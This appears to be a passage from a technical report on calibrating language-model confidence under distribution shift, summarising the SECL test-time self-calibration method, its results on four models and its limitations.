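The simpler version made calibration worse on new maths questions. The version with a learned score, which also uses the model's internal state, improved all three averages. Its remaining error on question answering, 15.7 points, is large for anyone who wants a success rate. An estimate could be off by that full amount, which is almost the difference between the running example's 58% and 40%. That figure is also an average over several models and shifts, so the error in a particular deployment could be larger.

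Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, take their signal from the model's judgment of its own answer. Their method, SECL, works like this:

1. Watch for a change in how uncertain the model is about its next words, which may mean that a new kind of question has arrived.
2. For the next 50 questions, ask an unmodified copy of the model whether its answer is true or false.
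3. Ask the same about several alternative answers, because models tend to approve whatever they are shown, and turn the results into one score.
4. If the model's stated confidence differs clearly from that score, adjust its weights slightly to bring the two closer.

Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on a stream of 2,000 questions that moved from school mathematics to general knowledge, then science, then common misconceptions. They also ran the stream in reverse. The last two columns of the table are for the original order and show how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

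| Model | Original error | Error after SECL | Error after SECL, reverse order | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 51% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.5 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 68% | 64% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 25.6 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 56% | 55% |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 25.1 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 60% | 52% |

Calibration error fell by 56% to 78% in the original order but by less in the reverse order, with only a 16% reduction for the larger Llama model. For three of the four models, confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who used it to choose which answers to check would have chosen less well, even though the confidence scores were closer to actual accuracy on average.

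SECL needs no labels while it runs, but Hedna and colleagues used labels to set it up. They chose these four models because their true-or-false judgments were better calibrated than their stated confidence, a comparison that requires checked answers. A fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, did not meet this criterion and did not benefit from SECL. They also used labels to choose the method's settings by comparing calibration errors.

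Correcting with a poor signal can make calibration worse than not correcting. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the true-or-false score with agreement among ten sampled answers, Llama 3.2-3B's calibration error rose to 43 points, from 17 with no correction. Zollo and colleagues had good results with a closely related signal on other models. Whether agreement tracks correctness evidently depends on the model and the questions, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled answers whether it does in a given case.

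The error can also be low over a whole stream but high in part of it. Gemma's error after SECL was 5.6 points over all 2,000 questions, but 21 points on the 500 about common misconceptions. Those questions were only a quarter of the stream, and overconfidence on them could offset underconfidence elsewhere. A deployment that received only such questions would have the 21-point error.
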